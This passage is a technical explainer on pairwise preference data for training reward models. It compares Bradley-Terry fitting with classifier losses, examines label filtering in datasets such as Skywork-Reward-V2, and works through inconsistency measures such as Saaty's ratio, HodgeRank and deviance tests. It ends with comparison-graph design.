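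A single ranking gives several pairwise labels that cannot form a cycle. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, and the developers derived a label for every pair. In a 2025 survey on how its models should behave, OpenAI asked each participant to rank four responses, which gives six pairs. If people labelled the six pairs one at a time, there would be $2^6 = 64$ possible results, of which only $4! = 24$ fit an order. Ranking rules out the other 40, so cycles can appear only after several people's rankings are pooled. The six pairs also come from one judgement, so a loss that treats them as independent overstates the evidence.

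Recent datasets mostly have very simple graphs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* shows people two responses at a time. So do MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for training, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with how assistants use what they remember about a user. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), most prompts have one accepted response and several rejected ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which people pick their favourite of four responses.

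| Dataset | Responses | Labels | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 2 | 3–5 people per pair | three grades each way, no tie |
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 people per pair | clear or slight, ties allowed |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2 | 821 judgements from 87 people | two grades each way, plus a tie |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | usually 1 accepted, 2 or 3 rejected | 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts | accepted or rejected only |
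| Community Alignment | 4 | at least 10 people on each of 2,582 prompts | favourite only |

Comparisons between one accepted response and several rejected ones form a star-shaped graph, as do comparisons between one person's favourite of four responses and the other three. This graph has no cycles, and the labels don't rank the rejected responses. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, experts wrote the accepted response in 91% of pairs, so a reward model trained on those pairs might learn to recognise expert writing instead of quality.

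In PRISM, an older dataset, people rate each response from 1 to 100. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this allows a reward model to be trained on every pair, with an estimate of the margin between the two responses. The differences between one person's ratings sum to zero around any cycle, so each person's labels are consistent by construction.

When several people label the same pair, developers often reduce their answers to one label before training. *ResponseRank* randomly keeps one of MultiPref's four labels per pair, to imitate typical RLHF data, and ignores ties, which make up 26% of the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps the three labels that agree most with each other, drops the pair if those differ by more than two steps, and otherwise rounds their average to a whole grade. Suppose five people answer −2, −2, 2, 2 and 3, where positive numbers favour the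 second response. The rule keeps 2, 2 and 3 and records "better" for the second response. A Bradley-Terry fit to all five votes would give the second response log-odds of only 0.405, because the votes split 3–2. The dataset's high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) is measured after this filtering, which the paper names as one cause of the high agreement.

### Two ways to use the grades

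The usual loss ignores how strong a preference is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to include it. One subtracts a margin $m$, larger for stronger preferences, from the score difference inside $\sigma$. The other, called scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplies the whole loss by $m$.

Multiplying the loss by 3 has the same effect as recording the label three times, so a strong preference counts as more votes. Subtracting a margin of 3 from the score gap instead treats a strong preference as a larger difference in quality, which is closer to what the annotator said. With this margin, a score gap of 3 still leaves a loss of $\log 2$, the same as for a 50/50 prediction, so training pushes the gap well beyond 3.

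Chittepu and colleagues propose replacing numerical grades with judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. The score gap for the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one. They hold this margin fixed during each update because the network could otherwise lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference. They tested the method by training a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using scores from other language models instead of people. With a 3-billion-parameter model, one version was about 8 percentage points more accurate on held-out preferences than the best baseline, though it was more accurate on weak preferences and less accurate on strong ones.

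### Why sparse labels can be enough

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of labels grows. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding (the vector $\phi$ above) and that training comes close to the best possible fit. Each response needs only one comparison, because the model also learns about it from labels on similar responses.

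However, the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The error bound shrinks roughly like $n^{-a/(a+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the embedding, and $a$ is larger for smoother rewards. With $a = 4$ and $d = 4{,}096$, a million times more labels reduce this term by only about 1%. So the theorem doesn't explain why tens of thousands of labels can be enough. Presumably, they can be because human preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions in the embedding.

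The bound on errors in score differences also contains a factor of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is close to the true win probability. This factor grows as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so large gaps are hard to estimate, as they were for log-odds.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of the work by the same three researchers, sets out assumptions about annotators that lead to the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and always picks the response with the higher total. The labels look random only because biases vary between annotators. The difference between an annotator's biases toward the two responses is assumed to follow a logistic distribution across annotators.

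Real people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry model can also be derived from randomness in each judgement, so this inconsistency doesn't rule it out.

### Scores that only need the right order

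Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only needs scores that put the responses in the right order, which is less than Bradley-Terry provides. They call this aim order consistency.

RLHF often uses the scores for more than picking the best response. The training objective that Liu and colleagues give is the reward minus a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for moving the language model away from its original behaviour. The best solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The sizes of the score gaps therefore matter as well as the order, which makes order consistency better suited to choosing the best of several responses than to this kind of training.

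Their alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier, trained with every winner labeled 1 and every loser labeled 0, without using which responses were compared with each other. The score is the predicted log-odds of winning. If each response in the running example had its own score, A's 12 wins and 8 losses would give it $\log(12/8) = 0.405$, while B would get 0 and C −0.405, which is the same order as before.

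The classifier estimates how often a response wins against the responses it was compared with. It can therefore make the same error as averaging the filled cells in an incomplete table. With separate scores, it would again put R above Q in the example with P, Q, R and S. Choosing opponents at random makes this error less likely.

### The experiments

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each, with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model supplied the labels instead of people. It chose the response it scored higher with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between its scores. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 lowered the label error rate from 38% to 5%. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the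 original reward model scored that response.

The classifiers did better overall and were more robust to noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At $\beta = 1$, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

This result is surprising because $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated labels satisfy its assumptions at every noise level, so violated assumptions can't explain why the classifiers did better. The cause may be how the networks train on noisy data. The experiments also don't show how either method handles preferences that fit no consistent order, since the simulation always has a true set of scores. The theoretical guarantee for order consistency requires a model to agree with at least 85% of the labels. No model can be expected to do that on new data when more than 15% of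 the labels are wrong, as they are in most of the range where the classifiers had the advantage.

Neither approach requires both responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore tried random pairs from different prompts, which produced better reward models than pairs from the same prompt. To find out why, they scored ten responses per prompt and trained on either the two middle responses or the best and worst. Training on the middle two often failed unless they mixed the prompts. Mixing made much less difference with the best and worst. Two random responses to the same prompt differed in score about as little as the middle two, so the problem is probably common in practice.

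Part of this gain arises because the simulation produces fewer wrong labels when the gaps are larger. A reward model can also compare a poem with a piece of code as easily as two poems, because each already has a score. The experiments don't show whether people could make such comparisons reliably.

### Aggregating the votes first

Developers usually fit the network directly to individual labels. They could instead collect repeated votes on a fixed set of responses, fit Bradley-Terry scores, and then train the network to predict those scores. This requires a connected comparison graph for each prompt and enough votes to estimate the scores well. To keep the scores finite, it also requires either a prior or a chain of wins in both directions between every two responses. Detecting cycles requires at least three responses per prompt and separate judgements on the pairs.

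Direct fitting uses every repeated vote, so an 8–2 vote enters the loss as eight labels one way and two the other. If the network can assign any scores to A, B and C, both approaches give 0.272, 0 and −0.272 in the running example.

Aggregating votes into scores before training can give different results from training on the votes directly when the network can't match every score. Ordinary regression treats a score based on five votes like one based on five hundred, unless the developers add weights. Centring each prompt's scores at zero also teaches the network that the average response to every prompt is equally good, a judgement the labellers never made. Training on score differences within each prompt avoids this. The main advantage of aggregating first is that developers can check the votes for cycles before the network combines them with the rest of the data.

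*Introspective X Training* (2026) uses a similar procedure to score training documents, with labels from a language model. Each document takes part in seven comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into scores, and percentile cutoffs turn the scores into five quality levels, which the language model then uses in training. With so few comparisons, a document can win or lose all seven and have no finite score. This would happen to one document in 64 if every result were a coin flip. Reducing the scores to five levels makes this mostly harmless, but it also discards the size of the gaps between scores.

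Direct tests of the two approaches on human labels are hard to find. Researchers could use datasets with many annotators per prompt, if the annotators judged the same responses. They could train a reward model each way on some annotators' labels and see which model better predicts the other annotators' labels.

### Contradictory labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

Both approaches take the labels as given. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) focus on correcting them in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million, and trained their main reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss alone.

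The researchers first worked through about a million pairs in eight rounds. People checked some pairs with help from search engines and language models, but made the final decisions themselves. A group of language models labelled others, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. In each round, the researchers tested a reward model on the human-checked pairs, then retrieved up to eight new pairs resembling each one it got wrong. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was.

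The next stage involved no people, and the original labels on its pairs weren't human either. Pairs stayed if the best reward model agreed with their recorded labels, and language models judged the rest again. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. It kept a label if this model agreed with it and so did either the language models or the best reward model.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reversed labels from the discarded pool and added those pairs back. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Human checking seems to matter a lot. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. In a separate test, checking by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while checking under the full protocol, with tools and guidelines,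 added 3.2.

In this process, a label counts as a contradiction when it conflicts with a model's prediction, not when it forms a cycle with other labels. In the thirty-prompt version of the running example, the fitted model gives style A a 63% chance of beating C, so the filter would flag all six labels that prefer C. If the other judges agreed with the model and the developers reversed those labels, A would win 10–0 and the cycle would disappear. Filtered data may therefore fit Bradley-Terry better partly because the filter removes preferences that the model can't explain.

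Many of the reversed labels were probably mistakes, since adding the reversed pairs raised accuracy on a benchmark of human preferences from 77.3% to 79.8%. But the benchmark has only one correct answer per pair, so it can't show whether the process also removed legitimate minority preferences.

### Ratio tables filled in by language models

Some language-model evaluations now use the ratio tables of decision analysis, but with language models instead of people comparing criteria such as accuracy and tone. The resulting weights determine how much each criterion counts towards a response's score.

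Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, ask a language model which of two criteria matters more for a prompt. They ask about each pair in both orders and record a tie if the answers conflict. They record every other answer as the same ratio $\alpha$ and compute the weights with Saaty's eigenvector method. If the consistency ratio is too high, they have the model compare all the pairs again and keep the new answers only if they are more consistent.

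On six benchmarks, these weights predicted the preferred response better than equal weights did. On RubricBench, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.5%, or to 79.0% without the second round of comparisons. But Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, so the results may be worse on new data.

Using one fixed ratio can also make orderly answers look inconsistent. If $\alpha = 3$ and three criteria have a clear order, the two adjacent comparisons imply a ratio of 9 between the first and third criteria, but the table has 3. The consistency ratio is then about 0.12, above Saaty's usual limit. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the consistency ratio as a relative measure. With the row geometric mean, the order would depend only on wins minus losses, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

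He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, have the language model rate the strength of each pairwise comparison from 1 to 9. If the resulting table is too inconsistent, a program changes the entries that conflict most with the indirect comparisons. If that fails, the language model redoes the table. They calculate one set of weights with the eigenvector method. They calculate another by replacing each ratio with a range, which is narrower when the language model reports more confidence, and taking row geometric means. They attribute any difference between the two sets to the ranges, but they also changed the method of calculating weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

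Structured comparison helped weaker judges most. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with known correct answers, gpt-oss-20b chose correctly 69.8% of the time when it scored responses directly and 75.4% with the range-based weights. Qwen3.5-35B reached 87.4% with direct scoring on the same 1–10 scale, and no structured method did better.

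## How can inconsistency be measured?

Several measures quantify how badly labels contradict one another, including the consistency ratio, which Yang and colleagues use to decide when a language model should compare its criteria again. Some use only the direction of each label, and others use its size. In the running example, they all reflect the fact that the odds of 4, 4 and 1.5 multiply to 24 around the cycle, whereas consistent odds would multiply to 1.

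### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith's measure is the number of circular triads, or cycles of three items. If every pair has a label and there are no ties, we don't need to check the triads one by one. A triad without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two. An item that beats $w_i$ others plays that role in $w_i(w_i-1)/2$ triads, so the number of circular triads is

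$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2} .$$

Jiang and colleagues give an equivalent formula. In the running example, each item wins a majority against exactly one other item, so the sum is zero and the count is 1, the maximum for three items.

Ten items have 120 triads, of which at most 40 can be circular. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would produce 30 circular triads on average, because two of the eight possible results for a triad are circular. Someone who produced only 4 would therefore be answering far from randomly.

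Counting cycles suits binary labels, but it ignores margins. A cycle of three 51–49 votes counts as much as a cycle of three 99–1 votes. The count is also zero whenever the labels fit some order, even if the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C is far from the ratio of A to C.

### Saaty's consistency ratio

Saaty's consistency index measures how far the table's largest eigenvalue exceeds $n$, its value for a consistent table:

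$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n-1} .$$

The consistency ratio is the consistency index ($CI$) divided by the random index, which is the average $CI$ of tables filled at random with the whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals. Ágoston and Csató (2021), in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, give random indices of 0.884 for four items and 1.486 for ten. Saaty's limit of 0.1 applies to the consistency ratio.

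With three items, $\lambda_{\max} = 1 + t^{1/3} + t^{-1/3}$, where $t$ is the product of the ratios around the cycle. In the running example, $t = 24$, so $\lambda_{\max} = 4.231$ and $CI = 0.616$. Saaty's random index for three items was 0.58, which gives a consistency ratio of 1.06. Averaging over all 4,913 possible three-item tables instead gives a random index of 0.524 and a ratio of 1.17. Both ratios exceed 1, so the votes are more inconsistent than the average table filled at random.

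### The geometric index and the worst triad

The geometric consistency index goes with the row geometric mean. It adds up the squared errors of the log least squares fit and divides by the number of independent cycles in a complete table:

$$GCI = \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{i<j} (b_{ij} - s_i + s_j)^2 .$$

If the errors in the log ratios are independent and have the same variance, the index is the usual unbiased estimate of that variance. In the running example, all three errors are 1.059 in size, so the index is $3 \times 1.059^2 = 3.37$.

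Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez set limits for the geometric index that correspond to Saaty's limit of 0.1. When inconsistency is small, the geometric index is about $2n/(n-2)$ times $CI$. With three items the multiplier is 6, so the limit is $6 \times 0.1 \times 0.524 = 0.31$. The limit rises to 0.35 for four items and 0.37 for ten. A variance of 0.31 means that a typical judgement is off by a factor of about 1.75, which is easier to interpret than Saaty's limit of a tenth of the average $CI$ for random tables. In the running example, a typical judgement is off by a factor of about 6.3.

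Koczkodaj's index depends only on the worst triad. Csató and Bozóki define the inconsistency of a triad, $TI$, as the factor by which the direct ratio differs from the indirect one. Its logarithm is the sum of the log ratios around the triad, without the sign:

$$\log TI = |\,b_{ij} + b_{jk} + b_{ki}\,| .$$

Koczkodaj's index is $1 - 1/TI$ for the triad with the largest $TI$. In the running example it is $1 - 1/24 = 0.958$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

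| Measure | Running example | Hartvigsen's table |
|---|---|---|
| Circular triads | 1 (maximum 1) | 0 (maximum 2) |
| Consistency ratio | 1.06 | 0.016 |
| Geometric consistency index | 3.37 | 0.058 |
| Worst-triad index | 0.958 | 0.444 |

The worst-triad index can detect a mistake that the averages miss. Suppose a table's labels are all consistent except that someone enters one judgement of "four times better" backwards, as 1/4, which makes it wrong by a factor of 16. With four items, the consistency ratio is 0.41, far above the limit. With ten items, it is only 0.07, because the other 44 labels dilute the mistake. The worst-triad index is 0.94 in both tables. However, a larger table has more triads, so its worst one tends to look worse even if the person judges just as carefully.

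### The HodgeRank decomposition

Jiang and colleagues go beyond a single index and split the labels themselves into three parts. Their method, HodgeRank, writes each log ratio or log-odds as

$$b_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij} + h_{ij} .$$

The first part is the least squares fit. The second, called the curl part, consists of flows around triangles of the comparison graph. The third, the harmonic part, sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop. The three parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the data, and we can calculate each part's share of that total.

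| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.327 | 1.059 |
| B over C | 1.386 | 0.327 | 1.059 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.654 | 1.059 |
| Sum of squares | 4.008 | 0.641 | 3.367 |

The cyclic residual accounts for 84% of the squared log-odds and the scores for 16%. Jiang and colleagues call the residual's share the cyclicity ratio. Unlike Saaty's ratio, it doesn't depend on the unit. If a developer doubles the points for every grade, the cyclicity ratio stays the same, but $CI$ rises at least fourfold.

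A complete table, such as the running example, has no harmonic part because every longer loop can be built from triangles. When pairs are missing, we can find the curl part by choosing an amount of flow around each triangle so that the sum of the flows is as close as possible to the residual. The remainder is the harmonic part. Finding the curl part takes much more computation than finding the scores, since $n$ items can have up to about $n^3/6$ triangles.

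Jiang and colleagues interpret the curl part as local inconsistency and the harmonic part as global inconsistency. They argue that if most of the inconsistency is local, the order of items with similar ranks is unreliable, but the order of items ranked far apart can be trusted. In their example, gourmets can't agree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

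This reading needs care because items that form a triangle in the comparison graph may be far apart in the ranking. The triangle in the running example includes both the first item and the last. The split between curl and harmonic inconsistency also depends on which pairs people compared. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P, each by one point, and nobody compared the other two pairs. The graph has no triangles, so all the inconsistency is harmonic. If someone now compares P with R and calls it a tie, the loop splits into two triangles and all the inconsistency becomes curl, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

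The relative curl, a second index from the same paper, is better for judging individual pairs. It divides a triangle's sum by three times the score gap on one of its edges. If its absolute value exceeds 1, the average flow around the triangle is larger than the gap, so the order of that pair is doubtful. In the running example, it is 3.24 for A–B and B–C and 1.62 for A–C, so all three orderings are doubtful.

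Jiang and colleagues tried both indices on Netflix ratings. They picked six of the 25 films that had ratings in all 74 months of the data. Average ratings drifted over the years, so they compared two films only through customers who had rated both in the same month. The cyclicity ratio was 0.77 when they used average differences in stars and 0.30 when they used the share of customers who rated one film higher minus the share who rated it lower. For ratios of ratings they report a cyclicity ratio of 1.15, which must be a mistake, since by their definition the cyclicity ratio can't exceed 1.

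Only two relative curls exceeded 1, and both involved the pair *Witness* and *October Sky*. They were 3.60 in the triangle with *The Waterboy* and 4.13 in the triangle with *Interview with the Vampire*. The order of the two films also changed between methods, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that their placement should not be trusted. That seems right, but the relative curls are large mostly because the two films nearly tied. Their scores were 0.107 and 0.111, and dividing by such a small gap makes even a small inconsistency look large.

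The case also shows that the least cyclic data need not give the best ranking. Jiang and colleagues compared their rankings with one based on scores from a directory of film reviews. The ranking from vote shares, which had the lowest cyclicity ratio, reversed three of the 15 pairs in the reference order. The ranking from differences in stars reversed two, and the ranking from plain average ratings reversed four. However, six films are too few to support a firm conclusion.

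Averaging the votes on each pair before the split also hides how much people disagree about that pair. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) keeps every person's label separate. It adds one part to the split for disagreement about the same pair and another for position bias, a person's tendency to favour whichever item comes first. If we code the 30 votes in the running example as +1 or −1, disagreement within pairs accounts for about 75% of their sum of squares, the cycle for 22%, and scores for less than 4%.

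### Could the cycle be due to chance?

The indices above don't depend on how many votes produced the log-odds, so they can't be used to distinguish a real contradiction from noise. If three responses are equally good and ten people vote at random on each pair, the resulting table exceeds Saaty's limit about 37% of the time. With a thousand votes per pair, random voting would almost never produce a table over the limit, but a cycle much too large to be due to chance could still fall under it.

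The cyclicity ratio has a similar problem. If the log-odds are pure noise with equal variance, the expected ratio is the number of independent cycles divided by the number of pairs. That is 33% for three responses, 80% for ten and 98% for a hundred. A ratio of 80% among ten responses may therefore mean only that the responses are about equally good.

Vote counts allow a proper test. We fit the Bradley-Terry model and compare the votes with the numbers it predicts. The deviance is

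$$G^2 = 2\sum_{i<j}\left[y_{ij}\log\frac{y_{ij}}{m_{ij}p_{ij}} + y_{ji}\log\frac{y_{ji}}{m_{ij}p_{ji}}\right] ,$$

where, as before, $y_{ij}$ is the number of votes for $i$ over $j$, $m_{ij}$ is the total on the pair and $p_{ij}$ is the fitted probability. If the model is true and each pair has many votes, the deviance follows roughly a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of edges minus the number of items plus one. Each pair contributes one free vote share, and the fit uses up $n-1$ score differences. What remains is the number of independent cycles.

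In the running example, the pairs A–B and B–C each add 2.41 to the deviance, and C–A adds 2.22. The total is 7.04 on one degree of freedom (p = 0.008), so voters who followed the Bradley-Terry model would rarely produce a misfit this large.

Ten votes per pair is a small sample for the chi-squared approximation, but here we can check it exactly. Under the model, only the win totals carry information about the scores, so we can fix them at 12, 10 and 8 wins for A, B and C and list the nine possible results. Given these totals, the results that fit at least as badly as the actual votes have a combined probability of 0.025. This is still fairly strong evidence against the model, though weaker than the approximation suggests.

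Rejecting the model doesn't prove that the voters' underlying preferences form a cycle. Perhaps 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and the population is evenly split between A and C. No scores fit those figures, but no majority prefers C to A. This account fits the votes well, because an even split would give C six or more of the ten votes 38% of the time. To establish a cycle, we need good evidence for each of its majorities, and the 6–4 vote is too weak. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, the deviance would be 70, and an even split would give C 60 or more of the 100 votes only 2.8% of the time, so a real cycle would be the more plausible explanation.

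Data with a clear order can also fail the test. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 80% of the votes, there is no cycle. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two results imply that A should get 94% against C, so with enough votes the data fail the test. The misfit could come from the model's logistic curve, from groups of voters with different tastes, or from the way people answer.

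The test also assumes that votes are independent, which is doubtful if the same ten people judge all three pairs. It needs repeated votes on each pair, so it doesn't work when each pair has only one label.

### What changes when pairs are missing

A connected graph with $E$ labelled pairs and $n$ items has $E-n+1$ independent cycles. Ten items with every pair labelled have 36 such cycles, and each missing pair removes one until only a spanning tree is left. A spanning tree has no cycles, so every inconsistency index is zero and the labels cannot be tested for inconsistency. Most prompts in preference datasets for reward models have only a spanning tree. Developers can still apply the lack-of-fit test across prompts if they first sort the responses into groups, such as the three styles of answer in the earlier example.

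Saaty's ratio needs a complete table, so Ágoston and Csató fill the blanks with the values that make $\lambda_{\max}$ as small as possible. This makes the table look more consistent than it would if someone had answered the missing questions. To compensate, they recalculated the random index by generating a million random incomplete tables for each case and filling them in the same way. For four items it falls from 0.884 with no pairs missing to 0.583 with one, 0.306 with two and 0.053 with three. (The last figure isn't zero because they don't let the filled values go outside the range from 1/9 to 9.)

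For larger tables, they suggest a linear approximation that multiplies the complete table's random index by the share of independent cycles that remain. A table of ten items with seven pairs missing keeps 29 of its 36 cycles, so the estimate is $1.486 \times 29/36 = 1.197$, close to the 1.215 found by simulation. The allowance for inconsistency therefore shrinks in proportion to the number of independent cycles in which inconsistency could appear.

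The correction can change whether a set of labels passes. Suppose four items form a ring, three of the labels are "equal", and the fourth is a ratio of 4. The filled table has a $CI$ of 0.0404. Dividing by 0.884 gives 0.046, which passes, but dividing by the correct 0.306 gives 0.132, which fails.

The random index also depends on which pairs are missing, not just how many. With four items and two missing pairs, the remaining comparisons can form a ring or a triangle with one item attached. In *Refined thresholds for inconsistency*, Ágoston and Csató (2025) checked all 83,521 possible tables for each shape and found random indices of 0.265 for the ring and 0.317 for the triangle. Using the right index for the shape changes whether a table counts as consistent enough for 1,156 of the ring tables and 248 of the triangle tables. The effect is small, and with two missing pairs it shrinks as the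 number of items grows. It matters most when many people answer the same incomplete set of questions, because the same error then affects all of their tables.

### Does the 0.1 limit have any basis?

The limit is a convention, and Greco and colleagues call it arbitrary. Ágoston and Csató, who extend it, concede that applying a sharp cutoff to something as vague as "large inconsistency" is strange, but they keep it because it is an established standard.

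Random tables are also an odd standard for comparison, because the question is rarely whether someone answered at random. The limit doesn't reliably filter out random answers either. With the refined thresholds, 16.3% of all possible ring tables and 14.8% of the triangle tables pass, so someone who picked four answers at random would pass about one time in six or seven.

A low consistency ratio doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. Hartvigsen's table has a ratio of only 0.016, yet the order of items 2 and 3 is disputed. The geometric index implies a typical error of 0.24 in each log ratio, which gives the score gap between two items a standard error of 0.17. Items 2 and 3 are only 0.11 apart, so even these fairly consistent labels can't settle their order.

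Some conclusions can be safe even when the consistency ratio is high. In Saaty's school example, Lundy and colleagues report a ratio of 0.24 for the table of criteria, well over the limit. Yet school C almost never came first in Greco and colleagues' combinations of spanning trees. Whether inconsistency matters for a pair depends on how large it is relative to the gap between the two scores, so no single cutoff for the whole table works for every pair.

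There is little reason to apply the 0.1 limit to votes on AI responses. We can use the number of votes to estimate how much inconsistency to expect from chance, as the lack-of-fit test does. The limit is more useful for a single person's ratio judgements, where exceeding it is a reason to recheck the table.

### Finding the labels responsible

The log-odds in a single triangle aren't enough to identify the faulty label. In the running example, the 6–4 vote is the most likely to be a fluke because it is the weakest majority. But the cycle product would still be 16 if that vote had been 5–5, so a fluke there wouldn't explain the whole misfit.

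With four or more items, a faulty label usually appears in several inconsistent triads. In Hartvigsen's table, two triads are off by a factor of 1.8 and two are perfectly consistent. The two inconsistent triads share only the label between items 2 and 3.

Least squares errors give the same answer there, but they understate the problem because a faulty label pulls the scores towards itself. A fairer check compares each label with the value predicted from all the other labels. We can do this without refitting by dividing the label's error by $1-h$, where $h$ is the label's weight in the fitted difference between its two items. In a complete four-item table, $h$ is 1/2, so the suspicious label's error of 0.294 becomes 0.588, the logarithm of 1.8. The adjustment matters more in sparse graphs, where $h$ varies a lot. If a label is the only link between two groups of items, $h$ is 1 and the error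 is always zero, so no method based on consistency can detect a mistake in it.

Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors:

$$\sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\,|b_{ij} - s_i + s_j| .$$

This tends to fit most labels exactly and leave large errors on a few. In Hartvigsen's table, with equal weights, it puts the whole 0.588 on the label between items 2 and 3 and fits the other five exactly. It doesn't help in the running example, because every way of dividing the 3.178 among the three pairs gives the same total. For contradictions around long loops, Jiang and colleagues propose a related calculation that adds triangle flows until the remaining conflict lies on as few pairs as possible.

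Xu and colleagues look for individual labels that may be outliers. They allow a correction to each label and choose the corrections that minimise the squared size of the remaining cyclic part, plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the corrections. The penalty makes most corrections zero, and the labels with non-zero corrections are the suspected outliers. A weaker penalty flags more labels.

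They justify this by saying that the cyclic part is mainly noise and outliers. Jiang and colleagues disagree, because a cycle may reflect people's real preferences. In the running example, as the penalty weakens, Xu and colleagues' method first flags the six votes for C over A, as with the Skywork filter, even though those votes are the majority on their pair. The method finds the labels that conflict most with a single ranking, which are not necessarily mistakes.

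It is better to catch a suspicious label while the person can still explain it. Ágoston and Csató recalculate the consistency ratio after every answer. In their example, someone compared six summer houses in pairs. The ratio never exceeded 0.1 with the random index for complete tables, but with the corrected index it jumped at the seventh answer, which rated house 2 seven times as good as house 4. They conclude that this comparison is worth reconsidering.

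The alarm correctly detected a conflict among the labels, but the cause may be the scale rather than the seventh answer. In the earlier answers, house 1 was rated twice as good as house 2 and seven times as good as house 5. House 5 was rated three times as good as house 6, which was rated three times as good as house 4. Together, these ratings imply that house 2 is 31.5 times as good as house 4, but the scale stops at 9, so no permitted answer could have been consistent with the others.

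Developers should have a flagged comparison labeled again before they discard its label. A low index reached by deleting flagged labels is weak evidence that the remaining labels are right, because every deletion that breaks a cycle leaves fewer contradictions to find. If developers keep deleting until only a spanning tree remains, no cycles are left and the index is zero, whether or not the deleted labels were wrong.

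## Which pairs should be compared when not all can be?

If people compare only enough pairs to form a spanning tree, no contradiction can show up. The score difference between two items may also be very uncertain when only a long path of labels links them. A better choice of pairs reduces both problems, often with the same number of labels.

### Effective resistance

Suppose each label equals the true score difference plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. Draw the comparison graph as a circuit with a one-ohm resistor for every label. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ between two items is the voltage it takes to drive one ampere from one to the other, and it determines the variance of the least squares estimate:

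$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s_i - \hat s_j) = \sigma^2 R_{ij} .$$

This follows from the Laplacian system. Its right-hand side holds each item's total margin, and the errors in those totals have covariance $\sigma^2 L$, where $L$ is the graph Laplacian weighted by label counts. We get the scores by multiplying by the pseudo-inverse $L^\dagger$ ($L$ has no ordinary inverse because the scores' zero point is arbitrary), so their covariance is $\sigma^2 L^\dagger L L^\dagger = \sigma^2 L^\dagger$. The difference between the scores of items $i$ and $j$ therefore has variance $\sigma^2 (L^\dagger_{ii} + L^\dagger_{jj} - 2L^\dagger_{ij})$, where the expression in parentheses is the effective resistance between $i$ and $j$.

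Resistances add in series, and their reciprocals add in parallel, so ten labels on one pair act like a single 0.1-ohm resistor. Chen (2023) also cites Rayleigh's monotonicity law in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*. By this law, lowering one resistance never raises the effective resistance between any two nodes. Under this noise model, an extra label therefore never makes any estimate less precise.

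Take ten items and 90 labels, spread evenly over the chosen pairs. The variances are in units of one label's variance:

| Design | Pairs | Labels per pair | Average variance | Largest variance | Independent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Star | 9 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ring | 10 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1 |
| All pairs | 45 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 36 |

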